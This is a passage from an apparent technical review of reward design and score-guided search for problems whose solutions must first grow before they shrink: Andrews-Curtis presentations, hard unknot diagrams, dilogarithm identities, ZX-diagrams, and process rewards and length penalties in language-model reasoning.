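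*Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (Carreras, 2026) measures how the search grows as longer presentations are allowed. Carreras took presentations of length 14 that greedy search had failed to solve and looked for the routes between them and AK(3) with the lowest peak length, using a set of larger moves introduced after Shehper and colleagues' study. With these moves, the lowest possible peak is 19 for one presentation and at least 27 for two others. Ruling out peaks of 25 or less meant examining 6.2 million presentations, and ruling out 26 as well meant examining 13.5 million. If the number kept doubling with each extra letter, ten more letters would multiply it by about 1,000.

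Carreras also found that some first moves from the presentation with the low peak raise the length by only one letter, while every available first move from the other two raises it from 14 to 17 or 19. He stresses that these results apply to one set of moves, and that ordinary moves outside the set might give an easier route.

### A learner with a capped penalty

Greedy search must store every presentation it has seen, and it can't use what it finds in one puzzle to solve the next. Shehper and colleagues therefore also trained a reinforcement learner with *proximal policy optimisation*, a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. With a horizon of 200 moves, their best agent solved 431 of the 1,190 presentations. The best agent with 400 moves solved 402, and an agent with 2,000 moves solved only 219, though it was still improving when training ended. Greedy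 search had solved every presentation that the 200-move and 400-move agents solved.

Increasing the horizon during training worked better on hard cases. The agent began with 200 moves per attempt, and the limit rose to 400, 800 and finally 1,200 over 100 million moves of training. This let the agent learn from easy presentations before it faced the problems of long attempts. The best agent solved two presentations that greedy search had missed. One grew from 17 letters to 29 before it shrank, and the other grew from 19 to 30.

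These rises of 12 and 11 letters are more than twice the largest in any greedy solution. They are only upper limits on the rise each presentation needs, because a learner, unlike greedy search, doesn't tend to find the route with the lowest peak. Shehper and colleagues cut the agent's routes from 205 and 1,085 moves to 195 and 381 by removing stretches that had no effect.

The agent's reward allows such rises because it caps the penalty for length at 10 per move, while reaching the goal earns 1,000. Both presentations start well above 10 letters, so growing from 17 to 29 does not increase the penalty per move.

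This reward clearly ranks even a long solution above failure. Suppose the presentation stays at 10 letters or more until shortly before the end. An agent that solves it on move 195 loses at most 10 on each of the first 194 moves and then earns 1,000, so its undiscounted return is at least −1,940 + 1,000 = −940. An agent that stays above the cap for all 200 moves gets −2,000. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, the two returns are about −941 and −1,814.

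An agent could also do well by making the presentation short and then stopping. At length 3 it would lose only 3 per move, or 600 over the whole attempt, which is better than −940. But a pair such as x and yx is one move from the goal, so an agent that can get there would do better by finishing. The reward would favour stopping only if a very short presentation had a very long solution, and known cases give little reason to expect that. For example, AK(2) has 11 letters and can be solved in 14 moves.

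Without the cap, the ranking could reverse. If the penalty for each move were the full length, an agent that kept the first presentation at 17 letters for 200 moves would score −3,400. Solving it in 195 moves would score 1,000 minus 194 times the average length, which is better only if that average is below about 22.7. The average on a route that climbs to 29 letters might or might not be that low. For the other presentation, with a 381-move solution and a horizon of 400, the limit is about 22.6.

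The cap also has a drawback, because an agent that isn't penalised for lengthening a presentation beyond 10 letters isn't rewarded for shortening it towards 10 either. When n is 4 or more, the first relator alone has at least 11 letters, so 680 of the 1,190 presentations start above the cap, where every move earns −10. Until the agent gets a presentation below 10 letters, it has no more guidance than a reward for success alone would give, and it has to rely on what it has learned from easier presentations. Of the rewards that Shehper and colleagues tried, this one worked best, but their results don't show how much the missing penalty on setbacks contributed.

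### Larger moves that skip over the rise

When a lengthening step sets up the shortening step that follows it, a program can treat the two as a single move. Krawiec and Swan's solution to the ten-letter example first lengthens a relator from 5 letters to 7, then multiplies it by the other relator, which shortens it to 2. If a program took both steps as one move, the total length would fall from 10 to 7 without first rising to 12.

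Shehper and colleagues tried this by giving their agent extra moves made from sequences that often appeared in its own solutions. The improvement was modest. Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Hump Problem*, had more success with a hand-designed move, the *substitution*. It treats each relator as a ring of letters with no fixed beginning. The program cuts both rings and inserts one into the other at a place where at least one pair of letters cancels. With this move, the ten-letter example takes four moves, and its length falls from 10 to 7, 5, 3 and then 2.

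Greedy search with substitutions solved the 533 puzzles that had previously taken up to a million presentations each, and it examined at most 614 per puzzle. With a limit of a million per puzzle, it solved 640, including the two that only the learner with the growing horizon had solved before. It still used length to choose which presentations to explore. Part of the gain came from treating presentations as the same when their relators differed only by rotation, inversion or order, so the figures don't show how much came from hiding the temporary increases in length.

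Restricting a program to substitutions also rules out some setbacks, because it forbids multiplications in which nothing cancels. Fagan and colleagues cite a proof by Ivanov that substitutions are enough if the conjecture is true. The abstract of Ivanov's *On conjectures of Andrews and Curtis* (2016) gives a more qualified result. Allowing only "cancellative" moves makes no difference if the solver may add and remove generators, but it makes the conjecture false if the solver may not. If those moves are the same as substitutions, some presentations have no solution by substitution, even if ordinary moves can solve them all. Solving such a presentation would require lengthening a relator without any immediate cancellation, a setback that a program limited to substitutions could never take.

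### Two humps and a shortage of medium-hard puzzles

More computing time barely helped once the moves had improved. Fagan and colleagues' greedy search solved 604 puzzles when it could examine 10,000 presentations for each, 634 with 100,000, 640 with a million, and no more with ten million. They describe the puzzles as falling into two groups, easy ones and ones that no method can solve, with very few in between.

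This is a problem for training because learners improve most on tasks slightly beyond their current ability. McAleer and colleagues could produce Rubik's Cube training positions of every difficulty by scrambling a solved cube. But here, scrambling the simplest presentation mostly produces puzzles that greedy search solves by shortening them, and scrambling AK(3) produces puzzles that the programs reduce to AK(3) again.

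Fagan and colleagues collected more examples by listing 213,946 presentations of the trivial group with length up to 19 and keeping the 125,192 that greedy search could solve. Half of these took 51 search steps or fewer, so most were still easy. To make them harder, they used *automorphisms*, which are reversible substitutions for the generators, such as replacing every x with xy. Making the same replacement throughout the original solution solves the new presentation, apart from a few extra moves at the end, but the lengths along the way change. For example, xY shrinks to x, while xy grows to xyy. A solution in which the length fell steadily can therefore become one in which it rises a lot along the way.

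They then trained a second agent, the generator, to choose replacements that would defeat greedy search. It lost 10,000 points if the search solved the new puzzle. It gained 1,000 for each letter by which the length rose, 10 for each presentation the search examined and 1 for each move in the solution. Greedy search finds the route with the lowest peak, so the length term rewarded the generator for rises that no route by substitution could avoid. Fagan and colleagues included this term because they expect any solution to a potential counterexample to involve a large rise. The generator could earn more from search effort, however, because a search that reached its limit of 10,000 presentations added 100,000 points.

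The generator produced harder puzzles than random replacements did, and its output became a training set of 1,136,154 solvable presentations. The learner trained on this set used substitutions and a new neural network suited to rings of letters, and kept the same capped length reward. Fagan and colleagues trained five copies under each condition.

| Training data | Average solved, out of 1,190 | Range |
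|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 588.2 | 585–591 |
| Benchmark and the generator's puzzles | 605.4 | 600–610 |
| Benchmark and the short presentations | 607.2 | 605–610 |

A learner with ordinary moves and a different network had solved 457. Additional training puzzles clearly helped, but those designed to require setbacks helped no more than the ordinary short ones. The learner also trained on the 640 benchmark presentations that greedy search had solved, so these scores don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar puzzles. It solved none of the other 550.

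The learner solved fewer presentations than greedy search but usually found shorter solutions. Among presentations that took both methods at least 50 moves, greedy search found the shorter solution only twice. Fagan and colleagues attribute this to the learned value function, which can correctly rate a longer presentation as fewer moves from the goal. In these cases the growth in length was part of a shorter solution but was not needed to reach the goal, since greedy search had found a solution with the lowest possible peak length. Guiding a wider search with the learner's policy shortened the average solution from 13.77 to 12.39 substitutions, but the number of presentations solved remained 610.

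### Attempts to replace length

Well before these experiments, a 2012 study by Swan and colleagues found that length and several alternatives correlate poorly with the number of moves left. Krawiec and Swan cited that finding and responded by training a program to find better scores.

The training examples were presentations near the goal with a known number of moves left. Each candidate score was a list of moves. To rate a presentation, the program applied the moves on the list and counted the letters in the result. A presentation that is about to grow and then collapse can get a good rating because the program counts the letters after the collapse. The program ran 50 rounds of simulated evolution to find lists whose ratings matched the true distance as closely as possible, then used these scores together to guide a search for solutions.

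The search solved 19 presentations, in 6 to 25 moves, but none of those with three generators. Krawiec and Swan say that people and machines had failed to solve these 19 since 2001, but this can't be true of all of them, because the first on their list is the ten-letter example, and Miasnikov's 1999 result already covered every presentation of that length. They also don't report running the same search guided by length alone, so it is unclear how many of the 19 needed the new scores.

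Fagan and colleagues tested another replacement for length, the *automorphic number*, which is the shortest length that a relator can reach through any change of generators. If it equals 1 for either relator, the presentation has a solution. By this measure, 98 of the 1,190 benchmark presentations were solved before the search began, and on the others greedy search often examined fewer presentations than it did with plain length. But each step took about 100 times as long to compute, and the search solved no presentations that it had not solved with plain length.

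### How much of the difficulty comes from the score

Length is a useful guide on this benchmark, even though some presentations must grow before they shrink. Greedy search differed from breadth-first search only in its attention to length, and it solved nearly twice as many presentations within the same search limit. Of the 657 presentations that greedy search failed to solve at first, 107 were later solved by a search that still used length as its guide but had better moves and merged equivalent presentations. For those 107, scoring progress by length meant that more searching was needed to get past the increases in length, and the two changes reduced the searching enough for a solution to be found.

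The learner's reward ranks the known long solutions above failure, so a wrong ranking can't explain why the agents with fixed horizons missed them. The horizon is partly responsible, since an agent limited to 200 moves can't complete a solution that takes 381. But the agents with longer fixed horizons solved fewer presentations, which suggests that learning from rare and distant successes is also difficult. The cap adds to this difficulty by leaving the agent without guidance above 10 letters. Changing the moves and network raised the total solved by about 130 presentations, and extra training examples then raised the average by 17 to 19.

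Fagan and colleagues write that greedy search "fundamentally struggles" with puzzles that require the length to increase, and that further progress will need learning. Their results only partly support this. Greedy search solved all 640 benchmark presentations known to have a solution, while the best learner solved 610. The argument for learning rests on shorter solutions and on the finding that a tenfold increase in search brought no gain, rather than on puzzles that only a learner can solve.

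Nobody yet knows how much the score contributed to the failure to solve the remaining 550 presentations. Fagan and colleagues linked them into 261 sets, where solving one presentation in a set would solve the rest of that set. Some sets may have no solution, in which case even a perfect score would not help. Others may have solutions that begin with an increase in length too large for any search that examines shorter presentations first.

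## Experiments on knot diagrams, formulas and quantum circuits

Knot diagrams make clearer test cases than the unsolved Andrews–Curtis presentations, which may have no solutions. A mathematician can prove that a tangled diagram is a plain loop without having to untangle it, and can sometimes prove that untangling it requires extra crossings.

### Diagrams that must gain crossings

A *knot* is a closed loop in space, like a rope with its ends joined. A *knot diagram* is a flat drawing of the loop that shows which strand passes over the other at each *crossing*. The *unknot* is a loop that can be turned into a plain circle without cutting it. Its simplest diagram has no crossings, so the number of crossings is a natural score for progress in untangling it.

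*Unknotting Unknots* (Henrich and Kauffman, 2010) describes a theorem that Reidemeister proved in the 1920s. Two diagrams show the same knot if and only if a sequence of three kinds of move leads from one to the other:

- a type I move adds or removes a twist in one strand, which changes the number of crossings by one;
- a type II move slides one strand over another or pulls them apart, which changes the number by two;
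- a type III move slides a strand past the crossing of two others, which leaves the number unchanged.

In *The Unknotting Number, Hard Unknot Diagrams, and Reinforcement Learning*, Applebaum, Blackwell and colleagues (2024) call a diagram of the unknot *hard* if every sequence of Reidemeister moves that untangles it must add crossings before removing any. In other words, type III moves alone never lead to a diagram that a type I or type II move could simplify. The smallest hard diagrams in their collection have nine crossings.

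In *Hard Unknots and Collapsing Tangles*, Kauffman and Lambropoulou measure the size of the setback by a diagram's *recalcitrance*, which is the largest number of crossings on the easiest route divided by the number at the start. A ten-crossing diagram that must grow to twelve has a recalcitrance of 1.2.

The increases proved necessary for unknot diagrams are small. *Some petal diagrams of the unknot are hard* (2026) reports that some diagrams need at least three extra crossings, while many standard hard examples need only one. Henrich and Kauffman proved an upper limit on the increase, which grows only with the square of a measure of the diagram's size. By contrast, some Andrews–Curtis presentations must grow to thousands of times their starting length.

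### Millions of hard diagrams, found by accident

Applebaum and colleagues first tried to produce hard diagrams with a game between two learning programs. A setter complicated a diagram with Reidemeister moves, and a solver tried to untangle it with simplifying ones. They report "little success", although a similar generator produced harder puzzles in the Andrews–Curtis experiments.

Applebaum and colleagues then found millions of hard diagrams while working on another problem. Swapping the upper and lower strands at a crossing can change the knot, and a knot's *unknotting number* is the smallest number of swaps needed to turn any one of its diagrams into a diagram of the unknot. They trained an agent to find short sequences of swaps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the unknot and 0 otherwise. The agent produced 5,873,958 unknot diagrams that SnapPy, a standard program for studying knots,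 failed to simplify in 25 attempts.

To find which of these were hard, they listed every diagram reachable by type III moves and checked whether a type I or type II move could simplify any of them. This proved that 5,364,424 were hard and 408,195 were not, and the check ran out of time on the other 101,339. After they removed duplicates and diagrams that differed only by type III moves, 2,464,461 remained. The largest previous collection had 21 examples, of which 10 were not hard by this definition. *Hard diagrams of split links* (Lunel, de Mesmay and Spreer, 2024) notes that proofs of hardness still depend on exhaustive lists like these.

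SnapPy also has a stronger method that can move a long strand in one step. Applebaum and colleagues found 382 diagrams that survived both a million separate attempts with this method and a chain of 100,000 attempts, each starting from the previous result.

However, adding crossings is rarely useful on ordinary diagrams. As a baseline for the swapping task, Applebaum and colleagues tuned a program that picks moves at random. Only swaps carried a penalty, but the tuning gave weights near 100 to moves that remove crossings or leave their number unchanged, and weights near 1 to moves that add them.

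### An agent that can add crossings on purpose

Dranowski and colleagues, whose knot-simplifying agent came up earlier, wanted it to untangle hard diagrams. As a formula, their general reward for each step is

r = Δ − 0.5 × max(0, −Δ) − 0.02c − 0.05,

where Δ is the number of crossings the step removes (negative if it adds some) and c is the number left afterwards. After the change in crossings come the extra charge for an increase, the charge for crossings left and the step cost. Reaching the unknot adds 10.

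Suppose the agent adds four crossings to a ten-crossing diagram, removes four, and then finds that it can clear the rest in one step.

| Step | Δ | Extra charge | Crossings left | Step cost | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 crossings | −4 | −2 | −0.28 | −0.05 | 0 | −6.33 |
| 14 to 10 crossings | 4 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 10 to 0 crossings | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 10 | 19.95 |

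The detour loses about 2.6 in reward and clearing the diagram gains about 20, so the reward discourages the setback without ruling it out. An agent that kept repeating such detours would still gain overall if more than about one in eight led to the unknot. Staying at ten crossings also loses 0.25 per step, or about 46 after discounting over a full episode of 500 steps. The extra penalty breaks the shaping guarantee, but here it is too small to make giving up the better plan.

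A reward that permits setbacks helps little unless the agent has an action that causes them. Three of the agent's four actions call SnapPy's simplification routines, which try to reduce the number of crossings. Dranowski and colleagues added a fourth, *backtrack*, which makes up to eight random type I and type II moves that add crossings, then shuffles the diagram slightly with type III moves. Eight such crossing-adding moves add about 13 crossings on average, which would raise the penalty for the detour described above to about 7.

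The agent chooses when to add crossings and how many moves to make, but not where. Its only input is six numbers, such as the current number of crossings and whether a basic simplification would reduce it, so the agent has no information about the shape of the knot.

The program also blocks any of the three simplifying actions once it has increased the number of crossings. If the agent then chooses a blocked action, the program substitutes the next unblocked one. Removing a crossing or using backtrack lifts all the blocks. Dranowski and colleagues say the agent failed at its task without this rule.

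Their main result comes from a variant with a different reward. They tested it on the 385 diagrams in the released file of very hard cases, running each ten times with a limit of 500 steps. It reached the unknot in 3,641 of 3,850 runs (about 95 per cent), solving every diagram at least once and 266 of them in all ten runs. The training pool included the test file, so the result shows only how well the agent searches diagrams it has trained on.

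The variant gives each action a fixed reward, regardless of how many crossings it adds or removes. The three simplifying actions earn 3, 2 and 1, backtrack earns 0, each step incurs a penalty of 0.05, and reaching the unknot adds 10. Taken literally, this favours an agent that never finishes, because using all four actions once earns 5.8 after the step penalty, and an agent could repeat that cycle more than a hundred times.

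The variant's blocking rule is also stricter: it blocks a simplifying action whenever the number of crossings fails to fall. An agent that always tried the basic simplification would therefore move on to the other two when stuck, and then to backtracking. The rule alone can produce the setbacks, and Dranowski and colleagues do not report how well an untrained agent does under the same rule, so the 95 per cent figure is weak evidence that the agent learned when to accept a setback.

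In their work on unknotting numbers, they could prove that one search had to make a diagram more complicated before it could succeed. They wanted to swap one crossing in a 13-crossing diagram of the knot 13n2639 and get a knot with unknotting number 1, but none of the 13 possible swaps does this. The diagram also allows no type III moves and no simplification, so a search using Reidemeister moves has to add crossings first. Their program found a suitable swap in a 24-crossing diagram of the same knot. Lee has since found a different 13-crossing diagram of this knot that two swaps turn into the unknot, so the extra crossings were necessary only from the original starting diagram.

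### Untangling the same diagrams without learning

In *Hard unknots are often easy from a different perspective*, Cantarella, Schumacher and Shonkwiler (2026) describe ReAPR, a program that simplifies every published hard unknot they know of. It uses no machine learning and first looks for *pass moves*, which take a strand that runs entirely over or entirely under the strands it crosses and reroute it along a path with fewer crossings. In one example, a single pass move replaces a 12-crossing stretch with a 3-crossing one. Getting the same result with Reidemeister moves would require adding crossings and searching widely.

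When no pass move helps, ReAPR builds a three-dimensional version of the knot with as little vertical movement as possible and draws it from another angle, which often allows more pass moves. Cantarella and colleagues compared ReAPR with methods from SnapPy and Regina, another program for studying knots. The table shows the share solved and the total time for two collections from Applebaum and colleagues' work.

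| Method | 2.6 million hard diagrams | 384 very hard diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Regina, Reidemeister moves | almost none, 50 seconds | none, 0.01 seconds |
| SnapPy, pass moves and type III moves | almost all, 15 hours | 2 per cent, 23 seconds |
| SnapPy, algebraic method | all, 16 minutes | all, 0.16 seconds |
| ReAPR | all, 18 seconds | all, 0.12 seconds |

Regina's method never adds crossings, so it was bound to fail on diagrams that need extra ones. SnapPy's pass moves only reduce the number of crossings, yet they were enough for almost all of the 2.6 million diagrams. For those diagrams, a solver has to add crossings temporarily only if it is restricted to Reidemeister moves. The very hard diagrams are exceptions because Applebaum and colleagues selected them for resisting SnapPy's pass moves.

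Drawing the knot differently can remove the setback. A rectangular diagram uses only horizontal and vertical lines, with the vertical ones always on top. *Some petal diagrams of the unknot are hard* notes that no rectangular diagram of the unknot is hard, so a solver never has to make one more complex before simplifying it. This isn't true of petal diagrams, which draw the whole knot as loops around a single point.

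### Formulas that grow before they cancel

Calculations in particle physics often produce long sums of *polylogarithms*, a family of functions related to the logarithm. Dersy, Schwartz and Zhang (2022), in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*, trained an agent to simplify sums of one type, the dilogarithm Li₂(x). It could use three identities, which hold apart from logarithms and constants that are easy to restore afterwards:

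- reflection: Li₂(x) = −Li₂(1 − x)
- inversion: Li₂(x) = −Li₂(1/x)
- duplication: Li₂(x) = −Li₂(−x) + ½Li₂(x²)

Duplication replaces one dilogarithm with two, so using it can make the sum longer. Dersy and colleagues compare this to a sacrifice in chess. For example, the sum

Li₂(x) − Li₂(1 + x) + ½Li₂(1 − x²)

equals zero. Duplicating the first term increases the number of dilogarithms from 3 to 4, and two reflections then reduce it to 2 and to 0. But the increase is avoidable. If the agent reflects the second and third terms first, the number stays at 3 and duplication then cancels everything at once.

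The first reward they considered penalised every step for the expression's length and its number of dilogarithms. It was very sensitive to the weights on these two parts, and the agent mostly stopped using duplication. This may happen even when the penalty doesn't rank the plans wrongly. If the penalty is 1 per dilogarithm, the route that grows in the example incurs a total penalty of 4 + 2 + 0 = 6, and the route that doesn't grow incurs 3 + 3 + 0 = 6. But an untrained agent usually duplicates the wrong term or fails to follow up, so it learns that duplication makes things worse. The penalty can then discourage duplication even where duplicating a term would shorten the sum immediately.

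Dersy and colleagues replaced this penalty with a reward of 1 each time the number of dilogarithms fell to a new low for the episode, and did not penalise increases. In the example, the route in which the number rises earns 2, for reaching 2 and then 0, while the route that goes straight from 3 to 0 earns 1. The reward therefore favours a gradual reduction over a sudden one. In some runs they also subtracted 0.25 when the agent repeated an action without shortening the sum, to discourage looping.

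Agents that always took their preferred action solved 50 to 59 per cent of 1,500 sums that reduce to zero, compared with 13 per cent for random actions. Keeping the three most promising routes at each step raised this to between 78 and 89 per cent. All of these agents used the new reward, so the results don't show how much the length penalty had hurt performance.

A simple search that followed the score solved 91 per cent of the test sums, slightly more than any agent. It tried every identity on every term, kept the result with the fewest dilogarithms, and chose a reflection if there was a tie. It examined about 39 expressions per solved sum, compared with 15 to 20 for the agents that kept three routes. A reflection is always available and never increases the number of dilogarithms, so this search never accepted an increase, and at least 91 per cent of the test sums could therefore be solved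 without one.

Dersy and colleagues also trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write down the simplified sum directly. It gave a correct answer for 91 per cent of a different test set, which included sums that don't reduce to zero. This approach has no intermediate steps to penalise, but without a derivation, someone has to check the answer separately.

### Quantum circuits drawn as graphs

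A *ZX-diagram* represents a quantum process as a graph whose main nodes are called spiders. Local rules change the graph without changing the process, for example by fusing two connected spiders into one. Nägele and Marquardt (2023), in *Optimizing ZX-Diagrams with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to make these diagrams as small as possible. The reward for each step was the drop in the number of nodes, so a step that added nodes received a negative reward. Removing the same number of nodes later cancelled this penalty, apart from the effect of a discount factor of 0.99.

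One rule, called copy, can replace a pair of connected spiders with a new spider on each of the pair's outgoing edges. With six outgoing edges, this adds 4 nodes. If five of the new spiders can then fuse with neighbours, the number of nodes falls by 5, leaving the diagram one node smaller than at the start. The discounted return is about 0.85, so the detour is rewarded overall. Nägele and Marquardt tested the agent on diagrams like this and found that it had approximately learned when copying is worthwhile. They also show other learned actions that first increase the number of nodes and then allow several fusions.

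They compared the agent with a greedy method, simulated annealing and PyZX on 1,000 small and 1,000 large diagrams. The greedy method always takes the action with the best immediate reward and stops when every action would add nodes. Simulated annealing tries random actions and sometimes accepts one that makes the diagram larger, though less often as the search goes on. PyZX is a program with hand-designed simplification routines.

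| Method | Average nodes left, 10–15 spiders at the start | Average nodes left, 100–150 spiders at the start |
|---|---|---|
| PyZX, then the agent | 3.14 | 4.73 |
| Agent | 3.15 | 4.93 |
| PyZX, then greedy | 3.21 | 5.12 |
| Simulated annealing | 3.38 | 6.21 |
| Greedy | 3.59 | 10.66 |
| PyZX | 5.78 | 15.87 |

The agent trained only on small diagrams, but it beat the greedy method by a much wider margin on large ones. Simulated annealing used the same basic moves as the greedy method and also did better, which suggests that the greedy method did poorly partly because it rejects every increase.

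The timing of a penalty also mattered. Splitting a spider in two takes several actions, and the reward of −1 for the extra node originally came with the last one. Late in its search, simulated annealing would start a split without a penalty, reject the last action because of its penalty, and get stuck halfway. Nägele and Marquardt fixed this by moving the penalty to the first action.

Later work applies a similar approach to the circuits themselves. *Optimizing Quantum Circuits via ZX Diagrams using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that reduces the number of CNOT gates, which act on two qubits and cause more errors than single-qubit gates. A single rewriting rule can add arbitrarily many CNOT gates, so the program keeps every circuit it produces and the agent chooses which one to change next. The reward depends only on the best circuit so far. If the original has 20 CNOT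 gates and the agent goes through a circuit with 50 to reach one with 15, the reward is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25, the same as if the number had never risen. If every change makes the circuit worse, the reward is 0, because the original is still the best one.

### Where a simple score was enough

In all these tasks, a program rewrites a diagram, formula or circuit without changing what it represents, and the score is the number of parts. This number can rise because a move sometimes has to create new parts before they can cancel with others. Apart from the abandoned length penalty, the rewards that depend on the number of parts penalise such a rise little or not at all. If the number rises by four and immediately falls back, the penalty is zero when the reward depends only on the best result so far, about 0.04 in the ZX-diagram study, and about 2.6 in Dranowski and colleagues' general formula.

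Following the score was enough in many test cases, provided the program had suitable moves. Pass moves solved almost all the hard knot diagrams without adding crossings, and the score-guided search solved more dilogarithm sums than the trained agents. *Hard Diagrams of the Unknot* (Burton, Chang and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that most classical hard diagrams are easy to handle in practice. On large ZX-diagrams, running PyZX's routines before the greedy method left only about 4 per cent more nodes than the trained agent did. Larger moves had a similar effect in the Andrews–Curtis experiments.

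The score worked less well when a program could make only small moves on a large problem. On small ZX-diagrams, the greedy method without PyZX left 14 per cent more nodes than the agent, but on large ones it left more than twice as many.

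## Experiments on language models given step-by-step rewards or length penalties

A program that untangles knots can measure its progress by counting crossings, but a language model reasoning in words has no such simple measure. Designers therefore reward other signs of progress, such as whether each reasoning step looks correct, how many of a task's checks pass so far, or how little text the model has used. Each of these scores can penalise a step that the model needs. A wrong attempt lowers a correctness score even if the model later corrects it, and a long exploration lowers a score for brevity. An edit to a program can make passing tests fail until the model finishes the change.

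### Training on final answers alone

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action and the state is the text so far. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. If only one of eight answers is correct, each of its tokens gets 2.65 and each token in the other seven gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and their rewards do not change the model.

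Penalising every step of a wrong answer discards a lot of useful work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers from training and found that 88 per cent contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34 per cent of the steps. They also had a model continue from the correct openings of its own failed answers to 30 competition problems. On 8 of these problems, the model had failed all 32 attempts from the start but succeeded at least once from a correct opening. It had 32 attempts from each opening, though, so part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

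*Process rewards* give credit for intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified problem, a reasoning tree H steps deep with few correct paths. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning from final answers alone takes at least 2^H/H samples, while learning with their process reward takes at most H. For H = 20, that is about 52,000 samples compared with 20.

### Correct steps and useful steps

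Process rewards usually come from a second model that rates each step. In a design by Zou and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues use as a baseline, the reward combines the average rating with the correctness of the final answer. Suppose the two parts count equally and each step is rated 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Ten correct steps and a correct answer earn 1. If two of the ten steps are wrong but the model recovers and answers correctly, it earns 0.9. That is still more than a wrong answer would earn, but the reward discourages the model from trying anything that might not work.

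Liu and colleagues' own method removes this penalty from answers that end correctly, so they keep their full reward even if they contain wrong steps. It uses the second model only on wrong answers, to find the first error, and gives partial credit for the steps before it. They report that the method outperformed both final-answer rewards and earlier process rewards on several reasoning benchmarks.

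Wrong answers that contain a recovery fare worse. Suppose a model tries a bad substitution at step 3, notices the problem at step 4, starts a better approach and then makes an arithmetic slip at step 9. It gets no credit after step 2. Steps 4 to 8 are treated the same as the slip, although they include the correction the designer would want to encourage.

Another option, proposed by Setlur and colleagues in 2024, is to score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem, and a failed attempt reveals a pattern that raises the chance to 45 per cent, the attempt receives a reward of 0.15. A true remark that leaves the chance unchanged receives zero. Over a whole answer, these changes add up to the final result minus the starting chance, because the intermediate values cancel as they do in a sum of potential differences.

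However, the chance of success depends on which model finishes the work. If the current model rarely recovers from a failed attempt, its chance of success falls after one, so the score penalises the attempt even if a better model would have benefited from it. The learner in the five-state example had the same problem when it rarely reached the goal from complexity 6.

Measuring these chances normally means running many continuations from each step, which is impractical once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, instead compare a trained model with the version it started from, called the *reference*. Many training methods reward success while charging the model for moving away from its reference. Oh and colleagues prove that, if such training reaches its optimum, the advantage of action a in state s is

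β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give to the action, and β is the weight of the charge. The advantage here is how much better the action is than the value of the state it starts from. An action that training has made about 2.7 times as likely has an advantage of β.

Oh and colleagues used this score, the *progress advantage*, to choose one of eight finished attempts at tasks such as online shopping and customer service. Averaged over four benchmarks, the attempts chosen for Gemma4-4B succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.1 per cent for an average attempt and 45.4 per cent for a perfect choice. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 62.1, 54.7 and 67.5 per cent. The researchers picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates these results, but they report that using one fixed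 way for every task also beat the other scoring methods.

The progress advantage gives a necessary setback a positive score only if training has already made the model more likely to take it. If training made the model less likely to take it, the setback gets a negative score. One combination that worked well for choosing attempts scored each attempt by its worst step, so one misjudged setback could give a successful attempt a low score. Oh and colleagues tested the score on finished attempts, not as a reward for training.

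### What a charge for length does

Long answers take more time and money to generate, so some designers also penalise each token. Length is a poor sign of quality in any case. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small reasoning model's correct answers on one mathematics test averaged 3,518 tokens, while its wrong answers averaged 11,519. But hard problems tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes, so these averages don't show that cutting an answer short would make it more accurate.

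Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty per token can create a local optimum in which the model stops early. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and an attempt takes 12,000 tokens, about what the same model averaged on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty totals 1.2, so stopping immediately scores higher than even a certain success. At half that rate, a certain success scores 0.4 and correctly ranks above stopping. But a model that succeeds three times in ten averages 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 by trying. Trying scores higher than stopping only if the model succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time, and it may learn to give up long before it reaches that rate.

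No single per-token penalty suits every problem, because solution lengths differ so much. A penalty of 0.00005 per token subtracts 0.6 from the reward for a 12,000-token solution, but only 0.175 for a 3,500-token one.

Discounting avoids this problem because a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, but it shortens the effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer after 12,000 tokens keeps 30 per cent of its reward. With a factor of 0.999 it keeps about six millionths, so a quick guess with a one in a hundred chance of being right has a far higher expected reward than a 12,000-token solution that is certain to be correct. Fatemi and colleagues warn that a model may then fail to learn the value of a correct answer that takes a long chain of reasoning.

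Fatemi and colleagues present both points as arguments, but one of their experiments shows something close to the first. They trained the small model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it couldn't solve. Since the reward was always 0, the only remaining training signal was the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the model quickly settled on answers of fewer than 80 tokens. They think this happened because short answers incur less of that penalty. The model lost no reward by shortening its answers, but 80 tokens leave little room to find a solution later.

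Penalising wrong answers can instead make answers longer. This happened when the same model was trained with proximal policy optimisation and received −0.5 for every failure on four such problems. Fatemi and colleagues show that, under common settings, the average loss that training tries to reduce is roughly proportional to 1/T for a wrong answer of T tokens. Doubling the length therefore about halves the loss, even if the extra text does not help solve the problem.

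A model's answers can contain a lot of unnecessary text, and Fatemi and colleagues removed much of it without explicitly penalising length. They gave the model a second round of training on eight problems, relying on the fact that training favours shorter answers when the model is often right.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
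| AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% | 69.4% | 7,847 | 2,936 |
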